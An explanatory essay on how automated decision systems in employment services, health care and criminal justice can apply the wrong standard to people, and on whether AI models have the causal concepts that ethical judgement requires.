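# Normative mismatch in automated decisions, and whether AI models have the causal concepts that ethical judgement needs

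## What is the claim, and what does it rest on?

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking or verdict decides, or strongly influences, what happens to a person. Welfare offices, lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use such systems. One objection critics raise is that today's AI models find patterns in data without understanding what causes what, and that ethical judgement about people requires this understanding, so a human has to stay involved in the decision. This objection combines several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

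Many employment offices with more jobseekers than training places already use software. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, describe how public employment services in Australia, the Netherlands and Flanders predict which newly unemployed people will become long-term unemployed, which usually means still being out of work after a year. Services use such predictions in very different ways. The Flemish service has used them only to help staff decide whom to contact first, starting with the people at highest risk. The Austrian service planned to sort people by whether their prospects were good, bad or in between, and to concentrate its support on the middle group, on the theory that expensive courses do little for people at either extreme. So a very high risk score gets a jobseeker contacted sooner in Flanders, but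 under the Austrian plan it would have denied them most of the help.

### Normative mismatch

Suppose the office ought to give its places to the people whom the course would help most. If its software instead ranks jobseekers by how likely they are to stay unemployed, some people will lose a place because the software applies a different standard. "Normative mismatch" is the gap between the standard one ought to use to decide about a person and the standard the system actually uses. This is a working definition, since the phrase has no settled meaning, and it doesn't specify the right standard. Someone who thinks the places should go to the neediest, whether or not the course helps them much, will find a mismatch in different systems than someone who cares only about results.

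Several similar terms mean something else. Saxena and Jung (2025), who drew their list of risk factors from 774 cases, use "AI mismatch" for a model that performs worse than its task requires. A normative mismatch can exist even when a model performs perfectly. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) uses "mismatch" for the gap between what developers built a system to do and what the people deploying it assumed it could do. The "normative divergence" of *Artificial intelligence in government* (2022) is closer in meaning. It measures how consistently a government system's behaviour fits codified standards and the views of the people affected. But codified standards can be wrong, so a system could score well on that measure and still decide badly.

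The nearest established idea depends on how developers build these systems. An office starts with its records of past jobseekers. Each record lists one person's features, such as education, employment history and gender, along with a label: 1 if the person was still out of work after a year, 0 if not. Long-term unemployment, which the labels record, is the target. A learning algorithm adjusts a formula until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The finished formula then computes a score from a new jobseeker's features. If the formula is well calibrated, a score of 0.7 means that about seventy in a hundred people with that score stayed out of work for a year. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021), a German case study, calls this statistical profiling, to distinguish it from profiling by caseworkers or by fixed rules.

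To turn a score into a decision, the office has to choose a threshold and which side of it gets a place. It could give a place to everyone above 0.6, or it could refuse those same people as hopeless cases. The training data doesn't determine either choice.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use the term "predictive optimization" for arrangements in which machine learning predicts a person's future and a decision about that person rests on the prediction. They list "target-construct mismatch" among its recurring shortcomings. What an institution cares about is hard to measure, so developers train the model on something else. Long-term unemployment is then a proxy for need or for benefit from the course. This is one important way a normative mismatch can arise. They list separately the problem that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and that problem involves causes.

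### Three kinds of question about one course

Whether a jobseeker will be out of work next year is a different question from whether the course would change that. In *The Book of Why* (2018), computer scientist Judea Pearl and science writer Dana Mackenzie arrange such questions on a "ladder of causation" with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

Association is about which things occur together. Let $X$ be taking the course and $Y$ be having a job a year later. Then $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of a job given that we see someone on the course, and the office can calculate it by counting cases in its records. Intervention is about what happens if we act. Pearl writes $P(Y \mid do(X))$ for the probability of a job if the office puts someone on the course, regardless of what would otherwise have led that person to take it or not.

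The two can differ widely. Suppose the course has no effect, but caseworkers have tended to give places to keen jobseekers, who find work more easily anyway. Suppose also that half of all jobseekers are keen, and that 70% of the keen and 30% of the rest have jobs a year later. If caseworkers gave places to 80% of the keen and 20% of the rest, then 62% of the people who took the course have jobs a year later, compared with 38% of those who didn't.

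A structural causal model makes the difference exact. It is a set of equations that specify how each variable arises from other variables and from chance. With $K$ for keenness and a $U$ for the chance factors behind each variable, the office's world might look like this:

$$K = U_K, \qquad X = f_X(K, U_X), \qquad Y = f_Y(X, K, U_Y)$$

Keenness affects who gets a place, and both keenness and the place may affect who gets a job. To work out $do(X=1)$, one strikes out the middle equation, writes $X=1$ in its place and leaves the other equations alone. That cuts the link from keenness to the course. If the chance factors are independent of each other, the two probabilities become

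$$P(Y \mid X=1) = \sum_k P(Y \mid X=1, k)\,P(k \mid X=1)$$

$$P(Y \mid do(X=1)) = \sum_k P(Y \mid X=1, k)\,P(k)$$

and only the last factor differs. Counting in the records weights the average by how keen the course-takers were. The intervention weights it by how keen jobseekers are in general, which in the example gives 50% with the course and 50% without.

Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened if things had been different, often for one particular person. A woman whom the office refused, and who is still out of work a year later, might ask whether she would have a job by now if she had got the place. The average effect of the course isn't enough to answer her, because a course that helps many people may have been useless to her. With a structural model, one uses what happened to her to narrow down her own $U$ values, changes the equation for $X$, and recomputes $Y$.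 No experiment can check the answer directly, since nobody can both refuse her and admit her. Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, point out that every decision-maker has this problem, because the records contain only the outcome of the decision that was made.

A theorem shows that the records alone are not, in general, enough to determine the equations. In the example, the office could correct for keenness only if somebody had recorded it. Kern and colleagues note that even plentiful administrative data rarely let anyone recover the finer rules caseworkers used to choose whom to help. The analyst has to assume that no hidden factor affects both the choice and the outcome, or use a method that makes this assumption unnecessary, such as a lottery for places.

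### Knowing, reasoning and having the concept

When people say that a machine "doesn't understand causes", they may mean at least three things.

Causal knowledge consists of facts that a person can learn by reading, such as that training can improve someone's job prospects or that smoking causes cancer. Causal reasoning is working out an effect from a stated structure and some data, as in the sums above. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) defines causal reasoning as drawing conclusions from a causal model, and treats the step from experience to causal knowledge as a further type of reasoning, which it calls induction. A student who has memorised a hundred causal facts may still fail at the sums, while a spreadsheet can get them right with only the causal facts its maker typed in.

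Having a causal concept is harder to define. On a modest reading, a system has one if its answers distinguish "the course got her the job" from "people on the course tend to get jobs", even in situations unlike any in its training data. A more demanding reading also requires something inside the system that works as a model of how the world produces outcomes, and some philosophers would require more than that. Pearl and Mackenzie deliberately set aside what causality really is and follow Alan Turing in classifying a thinker by the questions it can answer. This makes the issue testable, but a critic can still object that the system reached the right answers in the wrong way.

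### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Ethical judgement about people needs causal concepts.
2. Current AI models lack causal concepts.
3. Humans have causal concepts, and will use them when they review what a model puts out.
4. So humans must stay in the decision.

The published versions of the claim are looser. The fullest is probably Brendan Dixon's *All AI's Are Psychopaths*, in Mind Matters, the news site of an institute that campaigns for the idea of human exceptionalism. Dixon, a software architect, argues that AI can neither ask nor answer "why?", that moral choice requires understanding what one's choices do, and that these gaps will put people at risk without human oversight. The line under the headline reads, "We can use them but we can't trust them with moral decisions." His evidence is an MIT experiment with a simple virtual world of moving objects, in which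 deep-learning models correctly answered about 90% of questions like "what colour is this object?" but only 10% of the questions about cause and effect. Dixon presents this as a limit underlying all AI systems, but the experiment can only show how the models it tested performed.

CCCB Lab, the blog of a cultural centre, published a similar essay in or before June 2018, prompted by a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict who would reoffend. The essay's author wrote that machine-learning algorithms have no causal understanding of what they predict, and wanted people to recognise when it is better to trust human intuition. The author also thought that even a machine with perfect causal reasoning would not make a judge, which is a different and arguably deeper objection. The first reason that Plus, a popular mathematics magazine, gives against letting machine learning vet job applications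 is that correlation does not imply causation. The World Economic Forum's *Causal AI* (2024), written for business readers, asserts that the probabilistic language of large language models "has no notion of cause and effect".

Pearl supplied both of the opening premises. In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he dismissed the achievements of deep learning as "curve fitting", impressive but limited to association. On ethics, a review of *The Book of Why* reposted by AIWS quotes the book as calling counterfactuals "the building blocks of moral behavior as well as scientific thought". For example, telling someone that they should have done better means claiming that they could have acted otherwise and that things would then have gone differently.

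Pearl did not draw the conclusion about human oversight. He wanted engineers to give machines causal models, and told Quanta Magazine that he fully expected robots with free will. Kern and colleagues don't draw it either. They argue that automated decisions need causal reasoning, and that it is generally mandatory for decisions touching safety, health or legal outcomes. But their remedy is for developers to state and check their causal assumptions, and to treat any that nobody can verify as a red flag against deployment. It doesn't include a caseworker who approves each output. The conclusion therefore depends on an unstated premise that a human reviewer is the only way, or at least the best way, to get causal understanding into the decision.

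In a law review article, Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that algorithms are not ready for the emotional and moral side of decisions about people, and might never be. They add that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. If they are right, premise 3 is doubtful even if every reviewer has a good concept of cause, because the reviewer must also apply that concept to a particular jobseeker with the file and time available.

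### Which models are "current models"?

Premise 2, that current models lack causal concepts, covers very different kinds of systems, and most published statements of it shift from one kind to another.

The employment office's risk scorer is of the oldest kind, a formula trained on a table of records to predict one outcome. It computes only an association, so the premise looks right for it. But a table of records can also be used to build other systems. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) studies Swiss jobseekers and reviews research that estimates the effect of each programme on each type of person and then assigns programmes accordingly, often with a "shallow policy tree", a short series of yes-or-no questions with a programme at the end of each branch. In a Belgian study that the paper cites, such trees led to better outcomes than either the caseworkers' actual assignments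 or random ones. Nobody would say that a policy tree has a concept of cause. But the researchers supplied the causal assumptions, and if those hold, the tree can still be used to answer a question about interventions, which may be what matters to the jobseeker.

Language models are the second kind. Developers train them to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, which is full of causal claims that people have already worked out. An office might use one to read a jobseeker's file and recommend a course. Pearl has shifted his position on such models. In a 2023 interview with Amstat News, the magazine of American statisticians, he allowed that one can learn a lot of causal information from books, but insisted that humans differ in being born with a causal template that they keep updating. A blog summary of another conversation, *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, says he called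 the output of language models a "salad of rumors", because taking over causal models from human text is not the same as learning causes from data. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, argue that models such as GPT-4 have falsified his criticism of AI, though they think structural causal models are still valuable and would equip machines with them. In a forum thread titled *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, one participant suggested that ChatGPT learns decision-making as well as knowledge by imitation, and can therefore show causal reasoning without having acted on the world during training. Experiments are needed to tell whether this is reasoning or well-chosen recall. The fact that language models work with probabilities is not enough to show that they have "no notion" of cause.

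Agents are systems that take actions, observe the results and use them to choose the next action. An agent in the employment office might book places, send reminders and track who finds work. Pearl originally criticised machines that learn from passively collected data, but an agent's data can include the results of its own interventions. Kern and colleagues make this point more technically about reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its actions. Because a known policy assigns the actions, their effects can often be identified without further assumptions, although identification problems return when the system observes only part of its surroundings. An agent that varied its reminders at random could find out whether they work. But it would still be running an experiment on unemployed people, and a good estimate of the reminders' effects would not settle whether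 the office ought to send them.

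## How can an automated decision apply the wrong standard to a person?

Software can apply the wrong standard for reasons that have little to do with whether it understands causes. People label the training records, choose what the model predicts and decide how to use its predictions. Any of these steps can build in a rule that nobody would defend if it were written down. The best measurements of this come from experiments on rule enforcement and from health care.

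### Spotting a feature and finding a violation

Suppose a school forbids meals that are high in sugar, contain a lot of fried food or lack a full serving of fruit and vegetables. A cheap way to automate the ban is to train a model to recognise these three features in photographs, then add a line of code that declares a violation whenever any of them is present. This model learns from factual labels, which record whether a feature is present. Normative labels record whether a person judges that the meal broke the rule. Because the rule consists only of the three features, it seems that both kinds of label should lead to the same verdicts.

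Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that they don't. They wrote four fictional codes with three features each: the meal policy, a dress code for an office or school, an apartment building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for forum comments. For each code they gathered 2,000 photographs or snippets of text and recruited people to label them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some people said which features each item had, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Others read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each way.

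People who only looked for features gave answers that implied more violations. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Clear cases lower these averages because the two groups mostly agree on them. Hardly anyone thinks, for example, that a man in a suit breaks a dress code. The groups' verdicts differed significantly on about 38% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. For meals whose features were in dispute, the figure was 63%.

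Differences in context don't fully explain the gap between people who saw the rule and people who didn't. What counts as "high skin exposure" depends on whether the setting is a party or an office, so the researchers told a third group what setting to imagine, but not the rule. A significant gap remained in all four cases. It also made no significant difference whether people gave their verdict before or after assessing the features, or whether they were asked about compliance instead of violation. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that people gave close calls the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation can hurt someone in a way that a wrong description doesn't.

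They then trained one set of models on the factual labels and another on the normative labels, and tested both on normative labels that neither had seen. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often flagged violations where people had found none. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. For forum comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one improved accuracy by about 2%, while keeping the small model and switching to normative labels improved it by about 5.5%. However, the results for comments were noisy and were not significant in every test.

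The researchers collected these labels between 2020 and 2022, and their models are small by today's standards. The age of the labels and the size of the models probably matter less here than in most machine learning papers, because the fault is in the labels, and a stronger model should reproduce bad labels more faithfully. The choice of people and items is a bigger limitation. The labellers were online workers, not teachers or judges, and the researchers deliberately picked items in which a feature was arguably present. They suspect that training on factual labels is standard practice for systems that make normative judgements, but could find no public example of a system that relied on such labels alone. The experiment therefore shows how the problem can arise, but does not measure how many people it affects.

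People could also dispute which labels are right. A school that wrote a strict rule because it wanted strict enforcement might regard the lenient verdicts as the error. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the normative labels as correct because the aim is to automate the judgements that humans reach, but they leave open whether people should settle the facts before judging. If human judgement is the aim, the straightforward fix is to pay for normative labels, or at least to test the model on some before using it. Such labels reflect the labellers' prejudices as well as their leniency, so the researchers recommend collecting judgements under conditions designed to limit bias, which costs more than reusing old decisions.

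### Spending as a measure of illness

In health care, the problem has more often been the target. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are scarce, so many systems buy software to find suitable patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

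The programme was for people with great health needs, but the score predicted what patients' care would cost. Costs are easy to count and usually rise with illness, but they also depend on how readily someone gets care. In this sample, Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 compared with 1.20), yet their care cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. A model that predicts such costs accurately will therefore tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient.

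At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that only compared predicted costs with actual costs could have missed the disparity, because the score was roughly equally well calibrated to costs for both groups.

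Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-audited the cost score in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, using the study's public synthetic data, which imitate the original records. They converted the score into a predicted number of illnesses and grouped patients who were alike in the features that predict illness. They detected no error on average over all patients, but the score understated illness in the sickest groups, which made up a third of the patient-years, and overstated it elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and within it a gap between Black and White patients remained. Correcting the score for very sick people in general would help many Black patients, but closing the remaining gap would need a separate correction. The synthetic data derive from records of 2013 to 2015, so these results do not show how the products on sale in 2026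 behave.

The obvious fix is to predict illness instead. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from a health policy foundation, Obermeyer and colleagues tried several alternative targets and judged each by how far it reduced the excess illness of Black patients at a given score. But the new target can still be a proxy. A count of recorded illnesses, for example, depends on who has seen a doctor and been diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. Compared with a standard that also counted blood tests, the model underestimated the risk for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though its inputs included race and ethnicity. Obermeyer and colleagues had some protection against this because they could also check laboratory results and vital signs, which also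 showed Black patients to be sicker at a given score.

Sometimes the better label doesn't exist. Using the same health data, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that a developer who has only the cost label can make a score more accurate about need and more equitable by leaving out some predictors. A variable may improve a forecast of spending because it tracks access to care, and including it can then make the score a worse guide to illness.

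Developers could have caught the original mistake before anyone used the product. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, a paper from October 2026, argues that checking the cost target against linked clinical data, group by group, would have exposed it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for choosing between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets, using data from only 1,024 patients. Both methods are improvements, but they work only once somebody has decided that the programme is for sick people and not for expensive ones. An insurer that only wanted to cut spending might have chosen cost on purpose, and then the mismatch would be between the insurer's goal and everyone else's.

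### Predicting an outcome when the decision is about something else

A decision can apply the wrong standard to a person even when the model behind it has good labels and a sensible target. Wang and colleagues imagine a state, West Dakota, that abolishes the minimum driving age. Applicants must pass a driving test and also a risk evaluation, a model that predicts whether they will have an accident in the next year. Neighbourhood and wealth are strong predictors, so a sixteen-year-old who drives well can fail because of where she lives. She can't usefully appeal, because nobody can tell her what she did wrong. Unlike the driving test, which measures her own ability, the evaluation relies on how people with her characteristics tend to fare. Many people would deny that this should settle whether she gets a licence.

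*Against Predictive Optimization* argues that most real arrangements of this type are no better and that we have merely got used to them. To test this, the researchers read 387 reports, articles and web pages from universities, companies, governments, non-profits and modelling contests, and found 47 possible examples of predictive optimisation. They chose eight for close study that were still in use, had enough documentation to criticise, and affected many people or had severe effects. The eight include COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, HireVue's assessments of job applicants, Upstart's lending model, and a child-welfare screening tool from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

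Wang and colleagues list seven shortcomings and report concrete or partial evidence of each in every case. One is the gap between a good prediction and a good decision. COMPAS illustrates several of the others. Courts care about crime, but crime often goes unobserved, so developers use arrests instead. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, a model can predict arrests accurately and still exaggerate how much more often Black defendants offend.

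COMPAS isn't especially good at predicting arrests either. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, people with little or no expertise in criminal justice did as well, and a simple formula with two features nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. Weak prediction is a different fault from a normative mismatch, though it makes a mismatch harder to excuse. The Epic Sepsis Model, used in hospitals, had a reasonable target but predicted poorly. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, an external check found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

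Even a decent predictor forces a choice between standards of fairness. Let $p$ be the share of a group whom police arrest again, $v$ the share of flagged defendants whom police arrest again, and $s$ the share of rearrested defendants whom the tool had flagged. The false positive rate $f$, the share of defendants flagged among those whom police don't arrest again, is then

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot s$$

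Suppose $v$ and $s$ are both 60% in two groups, so in each group 60% of flagged people are rearrested and 60% of rearrested people had been flagged. If half of one group and a fifth of the other are rearrested, the false positive rates ($f$) are 40% and 10%. People in the first group who are not rearrested are therefore four times as likely to have been flagged. Whenever $p$ differs between groups but $v$ and $s$ are equal, $f$ must differ too, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Critics of COMPAS pointed to a gap of this kind, while its defenders could point to measures on which it treated the groups alike. More computing power won't settle that argument, because the two sides want the tool to meet different standards.

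The remaining shortcomings arise after a developer has finished the model. A tool can be used in a place where the same score indicates a different level of risk. Wang and colleagues describe the Public Safety Assessment, another pre-trial tool, whose training data covered 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that used it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so detention thresholds that had looked reasonable led to over-detention. People also change their behaviour to get a better score, and proper appeals use up the savings that made automation attractive.

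We can't tell from the eight cases how common these problems are, because Wang and colleagues chose the cases for their consequences, and "partial evidence" is a weak standard. They claim only that the problems recur in important systems and that redesign doesn't easily remove them. From this they conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it. This seems reasonable for decisions as serious as detention, but it's less clear that a school should have to meet the same burden of proof to decide whom to offer extra tutoring.

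The best reply is that officials also use proxies. A minimum driving age, for example, is a crude proxy for maturity. Wang and colleagues themselves set out the case against traditional rules: governments seldom test whether they work, income thresholds treat nearly identical households differently, and interest groups lobby to get their favourite category included. Judges and caseworkers can be inconsistent and prejudiced, and a model that learns from their past decisions will copy the prejudice.

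So critics can't object merely to the use of a proxy. They can still object that a legislature which sets a driving age has to name the proxy in public and argue for it, whereas a learned rule uses whatever combination of features made the predictions more accurate. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, makes a similar point about reasons. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent, but has no good reason for the rule. There is a better reason for using a predictive model's features, because they do correlate with the outcome. Whether that correlation justifies refusing somebody a licence depends on what licences are for.

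### The person and the group

Many people object that automated systems judge them as members of a group of people with similar records, rather than as individuals.

*The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) gives the complaint a legal foundation. Suppose you buy a ticket for a concert at which 99% of the audience got in without paying, and a prosecutor charges you because you probably didn't pay either. Convicting you on those odds would be outrageous. Geddes argues that this is because your decision to buy a ticket would make no difference to what happened to you, and people have little incentive to obey the law if courts will punish them for what others did.

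She also compares two kinds of evidence about which company's ride-sharing car injured a pedestrian. In one version, an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time says the car was an Uber. In the other, there is no witness, but 80% of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. The numbers are the same, but the testimony seems like a better basis for making Uber pay. One difference is that the testimony depends on what happened in this case. If the car had been a Lyft, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same.

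However, the 80% figure for the witness is itself a statistic, which must have come from other sightings. Individual evidence therefore also relies on generalisation, and the contrast holds because this evidence responds to what the person did. That makes the objection very strong when a court decides whether somebody broke the law, but harder to apply to a bail hearing, which concerns something that hasn't happened yet. A judge who releases a man because he has a steady job is also relying on how other men with steady jobs have behaved. Statistical tools for this purpose are far older than machine learning. Geddes mentions a parole instrument from 1927 whose 21 factors included the race or nationality of the prisoner's father.

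The remaining objection in the bail case is to the grounds of the decision. One may think that a court shouldn't lock someone up because of facts he can't change, however well they predict, and this would apply equally to the judge. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that the worry applies in practice, because in many domains models are hardly more accurate than baselines that use only a person's circumstances and ignore anything attributable to the person's own agency. Geddes doesn't ask for a ban, and she also warns against nostalgia for the law's picture of a self-determining individual, since crime has social causes that can't be found by examining one defendant.

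The objection is weaker when a system allocates help, such as a place on a training course, because nobody is being accused of anything. A more modest version still applies, because a record can leave out the fact that matters most. The textbook chapter describes software for deciding who should get a state-funded caregiver. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because that person was an amputee. The software applied hand-written rules, so better machine learning would not have helped. Someone with discretion could have put this right, but only if they had met the applicant and not just read the form.

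A lawsuit in Minnesota may eventually show how a projection about a type of patient turns into a decision about an individual patient. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) describes a proposed class action against UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth, which alleges that the companies violated patients' insurance agreements by using an AI program called nH Predict to deny coverage for medical care. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that the families of two deceased patients brought the case in 2023, over care after a hospital stay. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide public benefits to older Americans. The plaintiffs say that the tool overrode physicians' decisions.

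An investigation by the health news outlet STAT, recounted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, claimed that internal documents set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days that the algorithm projected. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that the tool helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

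No court has yet decided who is right. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that two claims survived a ruling in February 2025. Both depend on how the insurer had described who makes claim decisions. The order of March 2026 made the company hand over many of the documents the plaintiffs wanted. Law360's case tracker, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, notes that these include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs a new deadline of September for expert evidence on whether the case can go ahead as a class action. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the parties were still arguing in August about which defences the company may raise.

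If the allegations are true, the plan promised a decision based on whether this patient needed more care, but the patient got one based on how long similar patients usually stay. If the company is right, staff used the projection only for planning, and there was no mismatch. Nobody could tell which account is true by inspecting the model alone, because the accounts differ on what employees had to do with its output.

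### Which of these mismatches involve causes?

Even a system that understood cause and effect perfectly would still find too many violations in the school canteen if people had trained it on factual labels. It could know what sugar does to children and still lack information about how people apply a rule.

The same goes for aims that a developer has left out. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for cases where a model's target only partly reflects what people care about. A company that hires salespeople by predicted sales may overlook how they treat their colleagues. The company could use causal knowledge to learn how rudeness affects sales over five years, but not how much decent treatment matters in its own right. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that specifying an objective immediately involves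 value judgements, especially when someone has to weigh several goals against each other. The choice between fairness measures for COMPAS is similar. The measures conflict for arithmetic reasons, but which one a person prefers may well depend on why the groups' arrest rates differ, which is a causal question.

The individualised-judgement objection is partly causal. The eyewitness is better evidence than the market share because the testimony would have been different if the facts had been, which is a counterfactual claim. But the objection also relies on the moral belief that courts shouldn't punish people for what others did, and a machine could understand counterfactuals perfectly without sharing that belief.

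The health care case is the most mixed. Unequal access to care causes spending to diverge from illness, and the programme adds to the distortion. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), which re-analyses the same public data, shows that cost misclassifies patients at substantially different rates depending on whether they were enrolled. This is probably because enrolled patients get closer supervision and more care, so they cost more for the same number of illnesses. The label for next year's model then partly reflects last year's decisions, and correcting it takes some understanding of how the programme affects spending. But an auditor could find the racial disparity without a causal model, by comparing scores with diagnoses.

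Obermeyer and colleagues also point out that finding the patients who will benefit most from the programme is a problem of causal inference, and that health systems avoid it by assuming that the neediest patients will benefit most. A perfect measure of illness would identify the sickest patients, but the hospital would still not know whether the extra nurses help them more than they would help other patients.

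## Why is an accurate prediction not yet a good decision?

An employment office with training places to offer, like the hospital with its extra nurses, needs to know what difference its decision would make to a person. A risk score doesn't measure that difference, however accurate it is.

### Two ways to fill a hundred places

Suppose an office has 100 places on a course and two groups of 100 jobseekers. Most people in group A will stay unemployed, and the course hardly changes that. People in group B have even odds of staying unemployed, and the course helps them a lot.

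| Group | Still unemployed without the course | Still unemployed with the course | Cases of unemployment that 100 places prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 30 |

If the office ranks people by risk, group A gets every place, and the office should expect 128 of the 200 people to be out of work a year later (78 from A and 50 from B). If it ranks them by how much the course would help, group B gets every place and the expected number falls to 100. With $X$ for taking the course and $Y$ for having a job a year later, as before, the effect for a group $g$ is

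$$P(Y \mid do(X=1), g) - P(Y \mid do(X=0), g)$$

A risk score estimates the second term at most. A better model might estimate the 80% and the 50% more precisely, but the office would still give the places to the group that gains almost nothing. Reversing the ranking would work here, but in another town it would fill the course with people who were about to find a job anyway.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether the people at highest risk are also the ones who gain most. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examined five data sets and found that the relationship between risk and benefit varied by domain. When the goal was to do the most good in total, choosing people by estimated effect did at least as well as choosing them by risk, and usually better, even when hidden factors distorted the estimates fairly badly. On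 some data sets, however, the two methods' results overlapped too much to say confidently which was better.

Risk scores have a practical advantage, because an office can calculate them from records it already has. Learning the 78% and the 20% requires an experiment or strong assumptions, and even an experiment may not be enough. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports a field experiment in which students were reminded to renew their financial aid. The experiment was large enough to measure the average effect of a reminder, but it was still difficult to estimate precisely which students benefited most. An office with a small budget might reasonably start with the risk score, as long as it treats "the riskiest gain most" as a guess to check.

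### The effects don't settle who should get the places

Even if the office knew all four percentages exactly, someone could object to giving every place to group B. The people in group A are worse off, and many people believe that the worst off should get public help first. On that view, the office would be abandoning the neediest people because they are hard to help.

One way to take this seriously is to give each job found in group A more weight than one found in group B. Since the course prevents 2 cases in group A and 30 in group B, the weight would have to be more than fifteen before group A should get the places. Few people would go that far, but if the effects were 10 and 15 points, a weight of just over one and a half would be enough. *Comparing Targeting Strategies* also uses a welfare measure that gives extra weight to people at higher risk. This narrowed the gap between the two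 methods, though choosing by effect still did better in the comparisons it reports.

Someone else might reject adding up outcomes altogether. They could say that every jobseeker deserves an equal chance and propose a lottery, which would prevent 16 cases on average if all 200 people took part. Or they could ask why the office offers a course that does so little for group A. Perhaps those people need childcare or medical treatment instead, so the course's 2-point effect doesn't mean they can't be helped.

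Causal knowledge makes the disagreement clearer, because it shows that putting group A first leads to 28 extra cases of unemployment. But it doesn't determine whether that is too many.

### Why asthma looked like good news

The risk figures in the example describe what happens to people who don't take the course. Real records, however, describe people who got whatever help was usual at the time. A model trained on such records can predict a low risk for a dangerous condition because the people who had it got good treatment.

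*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the methods produced rules that people could read, and one of these rules assigned a lower risk of death to patients with a history of asthma.

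In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others, which is the opposite of what a doctor would expect. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and that care was effective enough to lower their death rate below that of other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract about the same case, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and so reach a doctor sooner.

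The rule was a correct forecast of who would die under the usual care, but using it to send somebody home could have been deadly, because there is no intensive care at home. The model estimated $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma})$, whereas the hospital needed $P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{send home}), \text{asthma})$. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since those patients would have received the same care.

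The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which are very hard to interpret. The researchers could have corrected them for asthma, for example by removing that feature and retraining. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they couldn't know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually vigorous care. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a simpler method that had learned the same asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing a single weight.

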